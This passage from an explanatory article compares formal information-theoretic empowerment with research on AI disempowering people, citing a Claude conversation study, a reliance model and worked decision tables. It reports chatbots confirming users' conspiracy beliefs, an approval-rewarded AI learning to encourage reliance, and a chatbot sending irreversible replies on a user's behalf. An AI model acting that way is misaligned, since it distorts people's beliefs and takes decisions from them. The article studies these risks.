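Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the process with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. None of these is measured in bits, and the paper cites neither the Hertfordshire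 group nor Turner.

An individual's empowerment could rise during relative disempowerment. Suppose shoppers who once chose among 1,000 products now choose among 2,000, while people's share of all spending falls from 70 per cent to 7 per cent. Each shopper's choice has grown by 1 bit, but people together have much less say in what the economy produces.

The formal measure does capture one part of the worry. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses "disempowerment" for a fall in the mutual information between a bystander's actions and future states. The paper notes that a state can remain accessible even if only other agents' actions lead to it, so measures based on reachability would miss the loss. A person would be in this position if machines kept them comfortable no matter what that person did.

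### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of individual users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values.

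This definition concerns what happens to someone, regardless of what they were able to do. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense, even though a locked cell leaves them little channel capacity. A millionaire who acts on a delusion is disempowered despite having many options.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in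 under 1 per cent of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and signs such as regret over a message the chatbot had written in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may not return to the same conversation to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

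Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. This could be a problem for developers who train models on such ratings. But when the researchers used a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses to select responses, the rate of disempowering ones hardly changed.

*Who's in Charge?* cites Kulveit and colleagues but none of the papers that introduced or developed the formal measure.

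### Where the formal and social meanings meet

Some work in 2026 brought the two together. Heitzig and Potham cite Kulveit and colleagues for the danger and Klyubin and colleagues for a measure they want to replace. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also opens with both. One of its authors, Tomáš Gavenčiak, belongs to the same Prague research group as Kulveit, who thanked him in the 2025 paper.

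Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled a person who relies more and more on an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the fraction of the time that the person follows the advice. After each message it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. (This η has nothing to do with the coding threshold.) With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, someone who starts at zero follows the advice 54 per cent of the time after ten messages, and the figure levels off at two thirds. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an AI rewarded for approval is never to encourage reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions of 16.

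Oberman defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the AI tells them. Oberman considers empowerment as a measure of this power but rejects it, because the measure has to show how far someone has fallen short of what they could have attained alone, and a difference in bits doesn't show that.

Oberman and Sharma and colleagues disagree about whether losing a navigation skill to technology is disempowering. Oberman describes a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone, and counts this as a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered, since the lost skill isn't needed to see the world accurately or to act on one's values. Channel capacity could support either view, because it stays high if the calculation treats the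 device as a dependable part of the world and falls if the device might fail or mislead.

### Handing over a decision

Suppose someone has a job offer, asks a chatbot whether to accept it, and receives a draft reply. Across many of these conversations, the chatbot drafts an acceptance half the time, and the calculation treats them all as the same state. The table gives the person's empowerment from the moment the draft is ready and the chatbot's from just before it writes the draft.

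| What happens | Person's capacity | Person's effective empowerment | Chatbot's effective empowerment | Is the person situationally disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides independently, on good information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | No |
| The person always sends the draft, which fits their values | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | No |
| The person always sends the draft, which goes against their values | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |
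| The chatbot replies by itself, irreversibly, in line with the person's values | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | No |
| The chatbot replies by itself, irreversibly, against the person's values | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Yes |

Capacity doesn't change when the person starts sending every draft, because they could still delete a draft and write the opposite. Effective empowerment passes from the person to the chatbot. Song and colleagues' score would rate the chatbot as more capable because of this shift, while an assistant trained to empower its user should avoid it. The last column depends on whether the reply was right for the person, which affects neither number. Sharma and colleagues would still flag the second row as having potential for harm, because the person has delegated a decision that involves their values.

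A habit of deferring to the chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose the outcome follows the chatbot's draft 80 per cent of the time and otherwise follows the person's own preference, which is equally likely to be either answer. The outcome then matches the draft nine times in ten, which gives the chatbot 0.53 bits, and matches the person's preference six times in ten. If the habit is part of the world the person acts in, as in Oberman's model, the person has only 0.03 bits. If the person chooses to defer, their capacity is still 1 bit.

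Capacity can also be higher when a chatbot gives the wrong kind of help. If the chatbot made a two-option decision for a person but let them choose among 1,024 ways of wording it, they would have 10 bits of capacity, compared with 1 bit if they made the decision but had no choice of wording. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves more generally that a person can have a large capacity over details that matter to none of their goals.

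The stopping rule for coding assistants would treat the letter differently depending on its threshold, η. If acceptance and refusal are equally likely, the choice adds 1 bit. With η at 0.32, the assistant would learn to write the greeting and stop before the decision. With η at 4, as in the human study, it could learn to write past three such choices. If 95 per cent of similar letters accept the offer, the choice adds only 0.07 bits, so even with η at 0.32 the assistant might accept on the person's behalf. The rule leaves the person the decisions that are hard to predict, which are not always the ones that matter most to them.

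Kulveit and colleagues would be less concerned with a single letter than with whether employers still need anyone to accept their offers. If they don't, refusing an offer gives a worker no leverage, and employers may eventually stop making offers. People could then lose their influence over the economy even if they wrote every reply themselves, with accurate beliefs and in line with their values.
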